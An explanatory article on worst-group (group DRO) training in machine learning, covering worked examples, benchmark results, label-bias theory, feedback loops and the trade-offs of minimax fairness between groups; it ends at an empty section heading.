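# Training AI models for the worst-off group: how it can amplify bias, and the ethics of choosing which groups come first

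## How worst-group training works and why it raises ethical questions

Engineers usually judge a machine-learning model by how well it predicts on average. In worst-group training, they divide the data into groups, such as men and women or the patients of different hospitals, and judge the model by how well it predicts for the group it serves worst. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Researchers use it to stop models from relying on misleading patterns and to make them fairer to people. Worst-group training raises ethical questions because one model usually serves everybody, so changing it to suit one group can make it worse for another, and because someone has to pick the groups before training starts.

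### Average loss and small groups

A model learns from records. Each record pairs some features, say the pixels of a photograph, with a recorded label, which is the outcome written in the data. The loss on a record is a number that says how wrong the model's prediction is, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower it. Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, minimises the mean loss over all records. Suppose the records fall into m groups, with shares p₁ to pₘ of the data and mean losses L₁ to Lₘ. Average-loss training then minimises

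p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₘLₘ.

A group with 1% of the records gets 1% of the weight in this sum, so a model can fail that group badly and still score well. A group's share of the records may have little to do with how much its members matter. In the clinical setting of *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), it reflects how often doctors happened to order each combination of tests.

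A group's small size harms it only when the model that suits everyone else doesn't suit that group. This happens when a pattern holds in most of the data but not in the small group. Often the pattern is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the outcome that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of online comment moderation, where mentions of particular races or religions are correlated with toxicity in the training data. Models trained to minimize average loss learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. In slides for the paper, Liu and colleagues cite a model that classified 92.6% of comments correctly overall, but only 69.2% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people.

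### The worst-group objective and group DRO

Worst-group training puts a maximum in place of the sum. The aim is to find the model θ that minimises

max { L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) },

which is the worst-group loss. The lecture slides of Stanford CS221's *Machine learning* give the simplest procedure: find the group with the highest loss, adjust the model to lower that group's loss, and repeat. Jumping from group to group like this can make training unstable. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a smoother version. They give each group a weight, with the weights q₁ to qₘ adding up to one, and train on the weighted loss q₁L₁ + … + qₘLₘ. A weighted mean never exceeds its largest entry, and it reaches that entry when the worst group holds all the weight. So the model that does best against the least favourable weights is also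 the model with the lowest worst-group loss.

Sagawa and colleagues update the weights and the model in turn:

1. Pick a group at random, draw a record from it and measure the model's loss on that record.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to lower the loss on the record, with a step in proportion to the group's weight.

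Because the weight update is exponential, differences in loss between groups compound. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight until its loss falls below another group's, and then weight shifts to that other group. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, where any local minimum is also the global minimum), Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, but the proof does not cover neural networks. Run time differs from that of standard training by less than 5%.

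### A worked example

An example from Stanford CS221 uses six records. Group A is (1, 4) and (2, 8), and group B is (5, 5), (6, 6), (7, 7) and (8, 8). The model is a line through the origin, y = wx, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. Every label is correct. A's records lie exactly on the line with slope 4 and B's on the line with slope 1, but the model has only one slope and its input does not include a record's group. A's mean loss is 2.5(w − 4)² and B's is 43.5(w − 1)².

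| Training rule | Weight on A | Slope w | Loss for A | Loss for B | Mean loss, all six records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 33% | 1.08 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| Equal fixed weights | 50% | 1.16 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| Worst group | 81% | 1.58 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |

(The slides print a slope of 1.09 for the first rule and a worst-group loss of 15.59 for the last; exact arithmetic gives 1.08 and 14.64.)

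Average-loss training gives A almost no influence on the fitted line, partly because B has twice as many records. B's x values are also larger, so a given error in the slope adds about seventeen times as much squared loss for B as for A. Giving the two groups equal weight therefore barely moves the line.

Group DRO finds the weight that does move it. In this example, it starts from equal weights, refits the line completely at each round and uses a step size of 0.05. The first line has slope 1.16, with losses of 20.1 for A and 1.2 for B. Multiplying A's weight by exp(0.05 × 20.1) and B's by exp(0.05 × 1.2), then renormalising, raises A's share from 50% to 72%. The second line has slope 1.39, with losses of 17.1 for A and 6.5 for B, which raises A's share to 81%. The third has slope 1.60, with losses of 14.4 for A and 15.8 for B. B is now the worse-served group, so weight starts to shift back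 to it. The process settles at slope 1.58, where the two losses are equal.

A's loss has fallen by about a third, but B's has risen from almost nothing to 14.6 as a result, and the mean loss over the six records has doubled. The second line fits neither group well. At x = 1 it predicts 1.6 where the label is 4, and at x = 8 it predicts 12.6 where the label is 8. We can't determine by calculation whether the second line is better than the first.

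Two separate lines would fit everyone perfectly, but the model would then need to know each person's group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that using protected attributes as inputs is illegal in domains such as credit and insurance.

### Neural networks and fixed weights

A neural network with enough parameters can fit every training record perfectly, and this nearly defeats group DRO. If the loss is close to zero on every record, the worst-group loss on the training data is close to zero as well, and the weights have nothing to work on. Sagawa and colleagues met the problem on three datasets:

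- Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. Its 4,795 training images include only 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA consists of celebrity faces, which the model must sort by hair colour. Blond men account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The model must say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" go together with contradiction.

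The researchers grouped the examples in each dataset by their combination of label and misleading attribute. With ordinary settings, group DRO and average-loss training both correctly classified 41.1% of new images from CelebA's worst-served group. The remedy was to stop the network from memorising the training data, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by ending training early. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose to 86.7% for group DRO but fell to 37.8% for average-loss training.

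Fixed reweighting is a simpler alternative. The engineer gives each group a weight in inverse proportion to its size and then leaves the weights alone. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all three approaches and compared them (accuracy in per cent, average first and worst group second):

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Fixed reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
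| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Fixed weights work badly when a group's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn, as seems to be the case on MultiNLI. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the worst-group solution, like the 81% in the lecture example, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

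In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found a smaller advantage for group DRO. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, which covers toxic comments, and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, five times each. Group DRO averaged 80.5% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 78.8% for discarding records until all groups were the same size and 73.5% for average-loss training. Group DRO clearly beat the simple methods only on MultiNLI. Their average-loss baseline on Waterbirds reached 85.5%, against 63.7% in the earlier comparison, so part of the advantage first reported for group DRO probably came from a less thorough search for good baseline settings.

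### Inferring groups from high-loss records

Group DRO needs a group label on every training record, and these labels are expensive. Other methods use high-loss records as stand-ins for the neglected group.

One method minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst-predicted fraction α of the records. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the records, no group's mean loss can exceed the CVaR. As *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) explains, lowering CVaR therefore lowers an upper limit on the worst-group loss without requiring anyone to identify the groups. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) made the calculation practical for large datasets.

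In Just Train Twice, the engineer first trains a model briefly on the average loss and lists the records it gets wrong, then trains a second model on data that repeats each listed record many times. Liu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 64.4% for CVaR, 81.1% for Just Train Twice and 88.9% for group DRO. They attribute CVaR's lower accuracy partly to the fact that its worst fraction of records changes throughout training, while the list in Just Train Twice stays fixed.

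However, the list is imprecise. On Waterbirds it caught 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those images made up only 19.1% of the list. On MultiNLI the worst group made up just 2.2% of the list, so most of the extra weight goes to other records. Some records may be on the list because their labels are wrong, which matters a great deal when the labels are biased.

These methods also still need group labels. Engineers choose a model's settings on held-out validation data, and when Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, Just Train Twice's accuracy on CelebA's worst group fell from 81.1% to 40.6%. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the main network without group labels and averages 87.0% on the worst groups of three benchmarks, 3.1 points above the best earlier method with the same access to group labels, but it uses group labels in the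 validation data to refit the network's last layer and choose the final model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used validation data with the same imbalance as the training data, as a hospital with few records would have to, and this left too few minority records to choose settings reliably.

### Robustness and fairness

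Sagawa and colleagues test robustness to spurious correlations. One of their groups consists of waterbirds photographed on land, and no one's interests depend on classifying these images correctly. The designer knows that the background does not determine the species, so good accuracy on them is evidence that the model is using the bird's features rather than the background. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses groups that have even less to do with people. It sorts reasoning problems by how often a language model currently solves them. Giving more weight to the hard ones raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by about a tenth.

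Other researchers use the same objective for fairness between people. Diana and colleagues apply it to groups such as races or income levels and prefer it to equal error rates. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, define fairness as the highest possible worst-group accuracy and credit the idea to the philosopher John Rawls. Both literatures use worst-group accuracy as a measure, and *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that it can also serve as a fairness measure when the groups are defined by sensitive attributes. The two literatures also share test data. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues test their fairness method on bank fraud records grouped by age and outcome, and on handwritten digits, where the under-represented group is the numeral eight.

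The same equation applies whether or not the groups are in deep conflict. On Waterbirds they aren't, because a model that relied only on the bird could classify all four groups well, and a fall in average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% hurts nobody. In the lecture example, no single slope fits both groups, so if A and B are people, any change to the slope between 1 and 4 helps one and hurts the other. Although high scores on bird photographs are good evidence that group DRO can stop a model from relying on a false pattern, they are weak evidence that it divides errors between people acceptably.

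### What the objective leaves open

Grouping the same records differently can produce a different model. If we sort the six lecture records by whether x is odd or even, the even group, (2, 8), (6, 6) and (8, 8), has the higher loss at every slope. Worst-group training therefore fits only that group and gives a slope of 1.12. A's loss is then 20.8, barely lower than under average-loss training.

The algorithm's limits can dictate how groups are defined. CivilComments marks mentions of eight identities, including Muslim, Christian and LGBT, which gives 16 overlapping groups once each is split into toxic and non-toxic comments. Standard group DRO does not handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues used four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity. Training on these groups cannot distinguish a model that fails on comments about Muslims from one that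 fails on comments about Christians. Even when groups are chosen carefully, the method compares their averages. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average, in which case a rule that helps the worst-off group does not prioritize them.

The objective also takes the labels as given. Loss measures how far a prediction is from the recorded label, which is harmless in the lecture example because every label there is correct. But if one group's labels are wrong in one direction, a high loss may mean that the model has not copied the error, and giving that group extra weight will push the model to copy it.

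Someone must also decide which errors count. The method of Diana and colleagues can work with overall error, false positives or false negatives, but they note that the two narrower measures can favor useless models. For example, a model that never flags anyone has a false-positive rate of zero in every group, which makes it a perfect worst-group solution by that measure.

Diana and colleagues offer a relaxed version of worst-group training, in which the designer sets a ceiling on every group's loss and minimises the average loss within that limit. In the lecture example, a ceiling of 18 gives a slope of 1.32. A gets about half the improvement that full worst-group training would bring, B's loss rises to 4.4 instead of 14.6, and the mean loss is 8.9. Lowering the ceiling to 14.6 gives the worst-group solution, and raising it to 21.3 gives the average-loss solution. A designer who chooses a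 ceiling between those two figures is deciding how much B's loss should rise to reduce A's.

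## What theory says about biased data

Worst-group training treats the recorded labels as correct, so it can push a model to copy a bias in them. Researchers have proved that some kinds of reweighting undo some kinds of bias, but each proof assumes something about the true labels that the data alone can't confirm. Average-loss training isn't neutral either, because it can turn equal treatment into unequal treatment when badly served people stop using a service.

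### The lecture example with biased labels

In the Stanford CS221 example, A's labels of 4 and 8 are correct. Suppose instead that a biased recorder wrote them, and that A's true values were 1 and 2, on the same line as B's. The lecture does not cover this case, so the true losses below are a new calculation from its numbers.

| Slope w | A's recorded loss | A's true loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
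| 1.00 (fits all true values) | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.08 (average-loss training) | 21.3 | 0.018 | 0.3 |
| 1.58 (worst-group training) | 14.6 | 0.84 | 14.6 |

Moving from average-loss to worst-group training multiplies A's true loss by about 48. Someone in A with a true value of 2 gets a prediction of 3.16 instead of 2.17. B's loss rises just as it did before, but now nobody benefits. Worst-group training has therefore amplified the bias relative to average-loss training, but not relative to the data, since the recorded labels are four times the true values and the predictions are only 1.58 times the true values.

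The six records are the same in both versions, so an engineer who has only those records will compute the same losses and weights whether A's labels are right or wrong. More records from the same recorder wouldn't help. Only outside evidence, such as a second, independent measurement of some of A's outcomes, could show whether the labels are right. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) makes the more general point that, without a measurable ground truth, remedies for label bias depend on assumptions about each group's true labels.

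### When reweighting repairs the bias

With the right assumptions, a learner can recover from badly biased data. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a classifier that accepts or rejects people, for example job applicants, from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. They assume that:

- the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups and has the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly;
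- the classifier can use group membership, either directly or by inferring it from other features;
- the bias affects only the disadvantaged group, and depends on a person's true label but not on their other features;
- there is unlimited data.

Data can under-represent a disadvantaged group, meaning that some of the group's positive records (for example, qualified applicants) are missing, or it can have label bias, meaning that some of the group's positives are labeled as negatives.

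As an example that fits their model, suppose the best classifier accepts half of each group and is wrong about 20% of people. Of every 100 disadvantaged applicants it would accept, 80 are qualified. A biased recorder marks half of those 80 as unqualified, leaving 40 recorded positives and 60 recorded negatives. Measured against these records, rejecting all 100 produces 40 errors and accepting them produces 60. A classifier trained to minimize average loss therefore rejects everyone in the disadvantaged group.

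Giving the whole disadvantaged group more weight does not change the classifier's decisions. If every record counts double, rejecting produces 80 errors and accepting produces 120, so the classifier still rejects. The correction that Blum and Stangl analyse gives extra weight only to the group's recorded positives, until positives make up the same share as in the advantaged group. In the example, each positive counts three times, so the 40 positives outweigh the 60 negatives by 120 to 60, and the classifier accepts the right people again.

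They also analyse equal opportunity, a form of equal-error fairness that requires the classifier to accept the same share of positives in each group. The best classifier meets this requirement even on the biased data because the recorder removes positives evenly, so the classifier still accepts 80% of recorded positives in both groups. A classifier that rejects the whole disadvantaged group would have to reject the whole advantaged group as well. In the example, that adds 60 errors for every 100 people the classifier should have accepted in the advantaged group and removes only 20 per 100 in the disadvantaged group, so it reduces total errors only if the disadvantaged group is more than three times as large.

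Equalized odds, which also requires equal false-positive rates, fails under label bias. Qualified people whom the recorder marked as unqualified look like false positives when the classifier accepts them. In the example, the best classifier appears to have a false-positive rate of 40% in the disadvantaged group and 20% in the other.

Blum and Stangl's results for recovering the best classifier are as follows:

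| Intervention | Under-representation | Label bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits | Yes, within limits |
| Equalized odds | Yes, within limits | No | No |
| Extra weight on the group's positives | Yes | Yes | No |

Equal opportunity works for any amount of either bias if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below a third.

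Reweighting fails under both biases because they can cancel out in the overall share of positives. Take 120 people, 30 of them truly positive, and suppose the best classifier makes no errors. If two thirds of the negatives go missing and the recorder marks half of the positives as negative, 60 records remain, 15 of them positive. That is a quarter, the same share as in the unbiased data, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the 30 people the classifier should accept are now recorded as negative, and any further bias would tip it towards rejecting them all.

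Blum and Stangl do not analyse worst-group training, but its effect can be calculated for the hiring example. If the groups are "advantaged" and "disadvantaged", worst-group training cannot fix the problem, for the reason given above. If the groups also depend on the recorded label, as in the work of Sagawa and colleagues, a classifier that rejects every disadvantaged applicant has a 100% error rate on the disadvantaged applicants recorded as positive, and the objective penalises this heavily. The worst-group solution then wrongly rejects about a sixth of the disadvantaged applicants whom the best classifier would accept, instead of all of them.

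The recovery result for equal opportunity does not require errors to be spread evenly. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends it to Massart noise, in which the error rate can vary from person to person below a ceiling.

### Two models of label bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness condition, such as equal shares of positives in every group. They also assume that the recorder tries to be accurate, so that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

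If the condition is equal shares of positives across groups, it follows that the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant within each group. Weighting positives and negatives in the opposite ratio cancels that constant. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with these weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, but with a somewhat different mix of people. To find the weights, their algorithm trains a classifier, compares the groups' rates of positive predictions, shifts weight towards the positives of any group whose rate is too low, and repeats.

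To test the method against known true labels, they took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". Ordinary training then classified 88.18% of the test images correctly. Their method reached 96.16%, close to the 97.85% from training on the true labels. However, they had specified that 2s should make up 10% of the predictions, and people with biased data usually lack that kind of information.

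In one of their tests, on a dataset about crime in US communities, the method cut the gap in positive predictions from 0.42 to 0.01, while its error against the recorded labels rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. That rise may be a sign of success if the recorded labels are badly biased, but it means the model has become much worse if they are accurate. The test cannot show which is the case, because the dataset contains no other labels.

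Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) reach a less favourable conclusion in *How to be fair?*. In their theory, reweighing corrects selection bias but not label bias. Reweighing is an established method that weights each combination of group and label so that positives are equally common in every group. Selection bias occurs when some people are more likely than others to enter the data. An example of label bias is a US health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs.

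The disagreement comes from how each paper models label bias. Favier and colleagues assume that the recorder flips labels at a fixed rate. Suppose half of a group's positives become negatives. Someone whose true chance of a positive label is 90% then has a recorded chance of 45%, and someone at 50% has a recorded chance of 25%. Restoring the true odds means multiplying the recorded odds by 11 for the first person and by 3 for the second, so no single weight is right for both. Selection bias and the bias in Jiang and Nachum's model both multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, so a single weight can undo either one.

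This is compatible with Blum and Stangl's result, which only requires each person to end up on the correct side of the line between acceptance and rejection. A factor of 3 puts the 90% person at 71%, which is too low but still above one half. An imperfect correction may therefore be good enough for a yes-or-no decision, but it isn't for a risk score, where the number itself matters.

The experimental support is mixed. In Wick and colleagues' earlier simulations, reweighing coped with selection bias and failed under label bias, as the theory predicts. In Favier and colleagues' simulations with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), reweighing did worse than they expected under selection bias too. They could not explain this, but suspect that random forests respond weakly to weights. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model to equalise its predictions between groups,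 did best under label bias but struggled with selection bias. An engineer who misdiagnoses the bias may therefore choose a remedy that makes the model worse.

Data can sometimes rule out a particular explanation of its bias. Favier and colleagues construct a small dataset of men and women with different degrees. Label bias could not have produced this dataset from a world where both sexes had equal shares of positives. A second dataset could have arisen that way, with the true share anywhere between one third and two thirds. They conclude that without prior information, nobody can determine which correction is right.

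### Worst-case training as a choice of data

Group DRO can have these problems too, even though it finds its own weights. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) shows that it is closely related to average-loss training on a different dataset. Any solution of the worst-group problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups, meaning that small changes to the parameters have almost no effect on that loss. For convex losses, such a point is also the minimum, as with the 81% weight on A in the lecture example. For neural networks, the point could in theory be a maximum, but Słowik and Bottou argue that the usual algorithms would not find such a solution, so in practice running them differs little from minimizing the average loss on a well-chosen mixture.

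Group DRO adds no information about the true labels. It sets how much each group counts in training, which an engineer could also change by collecting more records from group A. If group A's labels are wrong, either approach trains the model more heavily on wrong labels.

Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. Any local minimum of the average loss over a mixture of the groups solves a worst-group problem, provided the engineer subtracts a suitable constant from each group's loss before comparing the losses. Ordinary group DRO subtracts the same constant from every group's loss, which treats the groups as equally difficult. If one group's data come from bad cameras, its loss will always be the highest, and training will greatly reduce accuracy on the other groups for small gains on that one.

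One suggestion is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained for that group alone. Training then minimises how much each group loses by sharing a model. This helps when a group's outcomes are hard to predict, but it doesn't protect against biased labels. In the lecture example, a line with slope 4 fits A's records perfectly whether or not the labels are true, so the amount subtracted is zero in both cases. In the hiring example, the model with the lowest recorded error for the disadvantaged group rejects everyone. Its recorded error is 25%, compared with 35% for the best classifier, so the method would use rejecting everyone as its benchmark for that group.

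They advise training a separate model for each group first. No shared model can do better for a group than the best model built for it alone, so if the separate models' results are unacceptable, the engineer should improve the data or the model before trying worst-group training. They also recommend a trial deployment to look for vulnerable groups the designer missed.

### When group membership is wrong

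Group labels can be wrong as well as outcomes. Survey respondents may conceal their religion or sexual orientation, and engineers sometimes guess a person's social class from a postcode. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows that a model that satisfies a fairness rule for a recorded group can violate it for the true group by at most the total variation distance between the two groups' data distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If the errors leave the group's size unchanged, it is no greater than the share of the group's true members who are recorded in another group.

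The theorem also applies to a limit on each group's error rate. If no recorded group has an error rate above 20%, and the records misplace 10% of each true group without changing its size, no true group can have an error rate above 30%. The guarantee is weak for a group whose members are often misrecorded. It also assumes that the outcome labels are correct. The simple version fails when many people conceal the same identity, because the recorded group then shrinks.

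Wang and colleagues tested how errors in group records affect fairness, using US census data with three racial groups and Taiwanese credit data with three levels of education. They moved between 10% and 50% of people to a random wrong group. A model trained on the recorded groups violated the fairness rule for the true groups more as the errors increased. Two alternatives satisfied the rule on average at every error level. One is a form of worst-case training that enforces the rule for every version of the groups that the known error rate allows. The other uses a small dataset with both true and recorded groups to estimate which mistakes are common. Both had higher overall error than the model trained on the recorded groups, and the worst-case method generally had the highest. Worst-case training can thus protect people against errors in group records, but the designer needs an estimate of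 how common those errors are.

### How average-loss training can amplify disparity

So far, the danger has come from paying too much attention to a group with bad labels. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show that paying a group too little attention can also amplify a disparity, even when every label is right. They model a service, such as speech recognition, that its owner regularly retrains on data from current users. For each group,

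users next round = users now × retention rate + new users,

where the retention rate falls as the group's loss rises. A badly served group loses users and so supplies less of the next round's data. Average-loss training then gives it less weight, its loss rises, and more of its members leave.

A model that treats two groups equally at the start can still come to favour one of them. In one of their examples, the model must predict a single number for two groups whose true values are −1 and 1, with squared loss. If the groups are equally large, the best prediction is 0, and both have a loss of 1. If the share of users who stay each round is e^(−loss), 37% of each group stays. When one group gains a few extra users by chance, the prediction moves slightly towards its value, so more of its members stay and more of the other group's leave. Working through the equation shows that the difference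 in size grows by about 10% per round at first. Eventually the model predicts the larger group's value almost exactly. The smaller group's loss approaches 4, and about 98% of its members leave each round.

Whether this happens depends on how much the groups conflict and how readily people leave. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equal treatment is unstable if a small shift in the mix of users changes the groups' losses enough, given how sensitive retention is to those losses. In a simulated classification task, average-loss training began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size, but after about 300 rounds one group's accuracy had collapsed in most runs.

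Their remedy does not require group labels. It minimises the highest mean loss that any reweighting of the records could produce, as long as the new weights stay within a set chi-squared divergence from the original ones. In effect, records below a certain loss drop out and those with the highest losses count most, much as in the CVaR method. If the designer knows a lower limit on the size of the smallest group, they can set the divergence limit so that no group's loss exceeds this worst-case loss. Keeping the worst-case loss low then keeps every group's loss low. In the simulation, this held accuracy at about 80%, and a group with 1% of the users still had 75%.

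The guarantee over time also requires every group to start above the minimum share and supply more than that share of new users, and the worst-case loss to stay below a threshold in every round. For example, if a group supplies 20% of new users, the designer wants it never to fall below 10% of all users, and no group keeps more than 90% of its members per round, then the loss must be low enough for the group to keep at least 80% of its members per round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice, since the designer would need to know how people respond to errors.

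Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea with people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets, using average-loss or worst-case training and five mixes of African-American and Standard American English. They then paid 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the help of one system. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system, and the researchers fed these answers into their model of user numbers. Worst-case training raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 70% to 85%, but slightly lowered both for the majority.

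This is good evidence that worst-case training can help users at little cost to others, but weaker evidence that the feedback loop occurs in real services. The researchers assigned each participant a dialect they may not have spoken, and used the survey answers to simulate users leaving. The minority group also ended up more satisfied than the majority, which the loss did not predict. Participants' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

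Autocomplete avoids the problem of biased labels because the correct answer is the word the user wants to type. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, partly because the high-loss records it finds may not come from groups that have suffered discrimination. They add that an adversary can create high-loss records that look just like those of a neglected minority, and that such records, or very noisy data, make the method's guarantee much weaker.

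## What theory says about who gains and who loses

Even when labels and group records are correct, a single model often has to favour one group over another. Minimax fairness, the standard behind worst-group training, means making the error in the worst-served group as low as possible. It compares well with equal-error fairness, which requires the same error in every group, but it is a poorer guide when one group's outcomes are harder to predict than another's, or when the model allocates a fixed number of places.

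### Minimax and equal-error fairness

Diana and colleagues show that no group has a higher error under a minimax solution than under an equal-error one. Suppose some available model has an error of 30% in every group. The minimax solution has the lowest worst-group error of any available model, so its error is at most 30% in every group.

Suppose that no model can bring group B's error below 30%, but one model reaches 30% for B and 10% for A. To equalise the errors, the designer has to raise A's error to 30%, for example by reversing a random quarter of the model's predictions for A (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%). Critics in law and ethics call this levelling down, because it harms A without helping anyone in B. The altered model is also a minimax solution, since its worst-group error is still 30%. The designer needs a further rule to exclude it, and Diana and colleagues choose the minimax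 solution with the lowest overall error.

One model can also meet both standards. In the Stanford CS221 example, a slope of 1.58 minimises the worst group's loss and gives both groups the same loss, 14.6. But a slope of 0.05 also equalises the losses, at 38.9 each, so equal losses alone don't make a model good.

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) works out when a designer who wants both low errors and a small gap between groups might raise both groups' errors. This can happen only if one group has higher errors even under the algorithm that suits it best, perhaps because hospitals record its medical data less accurately. If the algorithm can use group membership, all such designers give the worse-off group its lowest achievable error and disagree only about whether to raise the other group's error to narrow the gap.

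The argument for minimax fairness compares minimax solutions only with equal-error ones, not with average-loss training, which served group B far better in the lecture example. It also applies only to the measure the designer chose. Overall error, like the false-positive rate, can favour a model that flags nobody. If 10 of every 100 people in each group are ill, such a model has an error of 10%, while one that finds 8 of the 10 but wrongly flags 10 healthy people has an error of 12%. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that minimax methods count only inaccuracy or high loss as harm, when the harm that matters may be a missed cancer.

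### Three or more groups

Minimax fairness fixes the error of the worst-served group and leaves the rest open. Suppose two models have these errors:

| | Group 1 (10% of people) | Group 2 (10%) | Group 3 (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30% | 28% | 10% | 13.8% |
| Model Y | 30% | 15% | 14% | 15.7% |

Models X and Y are equally good for group 1, and breaking the tie by overall error favours X. Diana, Gill and colleagues propose a lexicographic rule instead in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021): minimise the highest group error, then the second highest among the models that remain, and so on. This favours Y, whose second-highest group error is 15%, compared with 28% for X. If the reason for minimax fairness is concern for badly served groups, it seems odd to apply that concern only to the worst-off one.

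However, the rule is very sensitive to small estimation errors. In an example adapted from the same paper, one model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% in three groups, and another has 52%, 0% and 50%. The designer can also mix them by choosing at random which model to use for each person. The exact rule selects the first model, since any mixture raises the worst-group error above 50%. But if the designer slightly misjudges the lowest possible worst-group error and allows 51%, the rule selects an even mixture with error rates of 51%, 25% and 25%, which halves group 2's error and raises group 3's from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that tolerates such misjudgments, and prove that a model that meets it on enough training data will also approximately meet it on new data.

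### Trading worst-group loss against average loss

A designer can also compromise between the worst-served group and everyone else. The ceiling on group losses described earlier is one way. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, suggest another, which mixes a share p of the whole population's data into each group's data. Training then minimises

(1 − p) × worst-group loss + p × average loss.

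Applying this to the lecture example gives:

| p | Slope | Loss for A | Loss for B | Mean loss | Weight of an A record relative to a B record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.16 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 18.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 4 |
| 0.29 or less | 1.58 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 8.3 |

As the last column shows, if the records are people, setting p to 0.5 makes a given reduction in loss for someone in A count four times as much as the same reduction for someone in B. The designer is choosing that ratio, and no further data could show whether four is the right number. A designer who sets p to 0.2 may believe they have compromised, but the result is the same as full worst-group training.

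*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses a penalty on unequal group weights. A stronger penalty brings training closer to giving every group the same weight, however small the group. In the method of Abernethy and colleagues, raising p instead brings training closer to giving every person the same weight. Choosing a relaxation therefore involves a value judgement even before the designer sets its strength.

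Mathematics can rule out models that are worse for everybody, but it often leaves many models to choose from. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) considers two groups where each group's best model makes lower errors on that group than on the other. In this case, every weighting of the two groups, from all the weight on one to all the weight on the other, is best for some designer who values low errors and a small gap between the groups.

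### When one group is harder to predict

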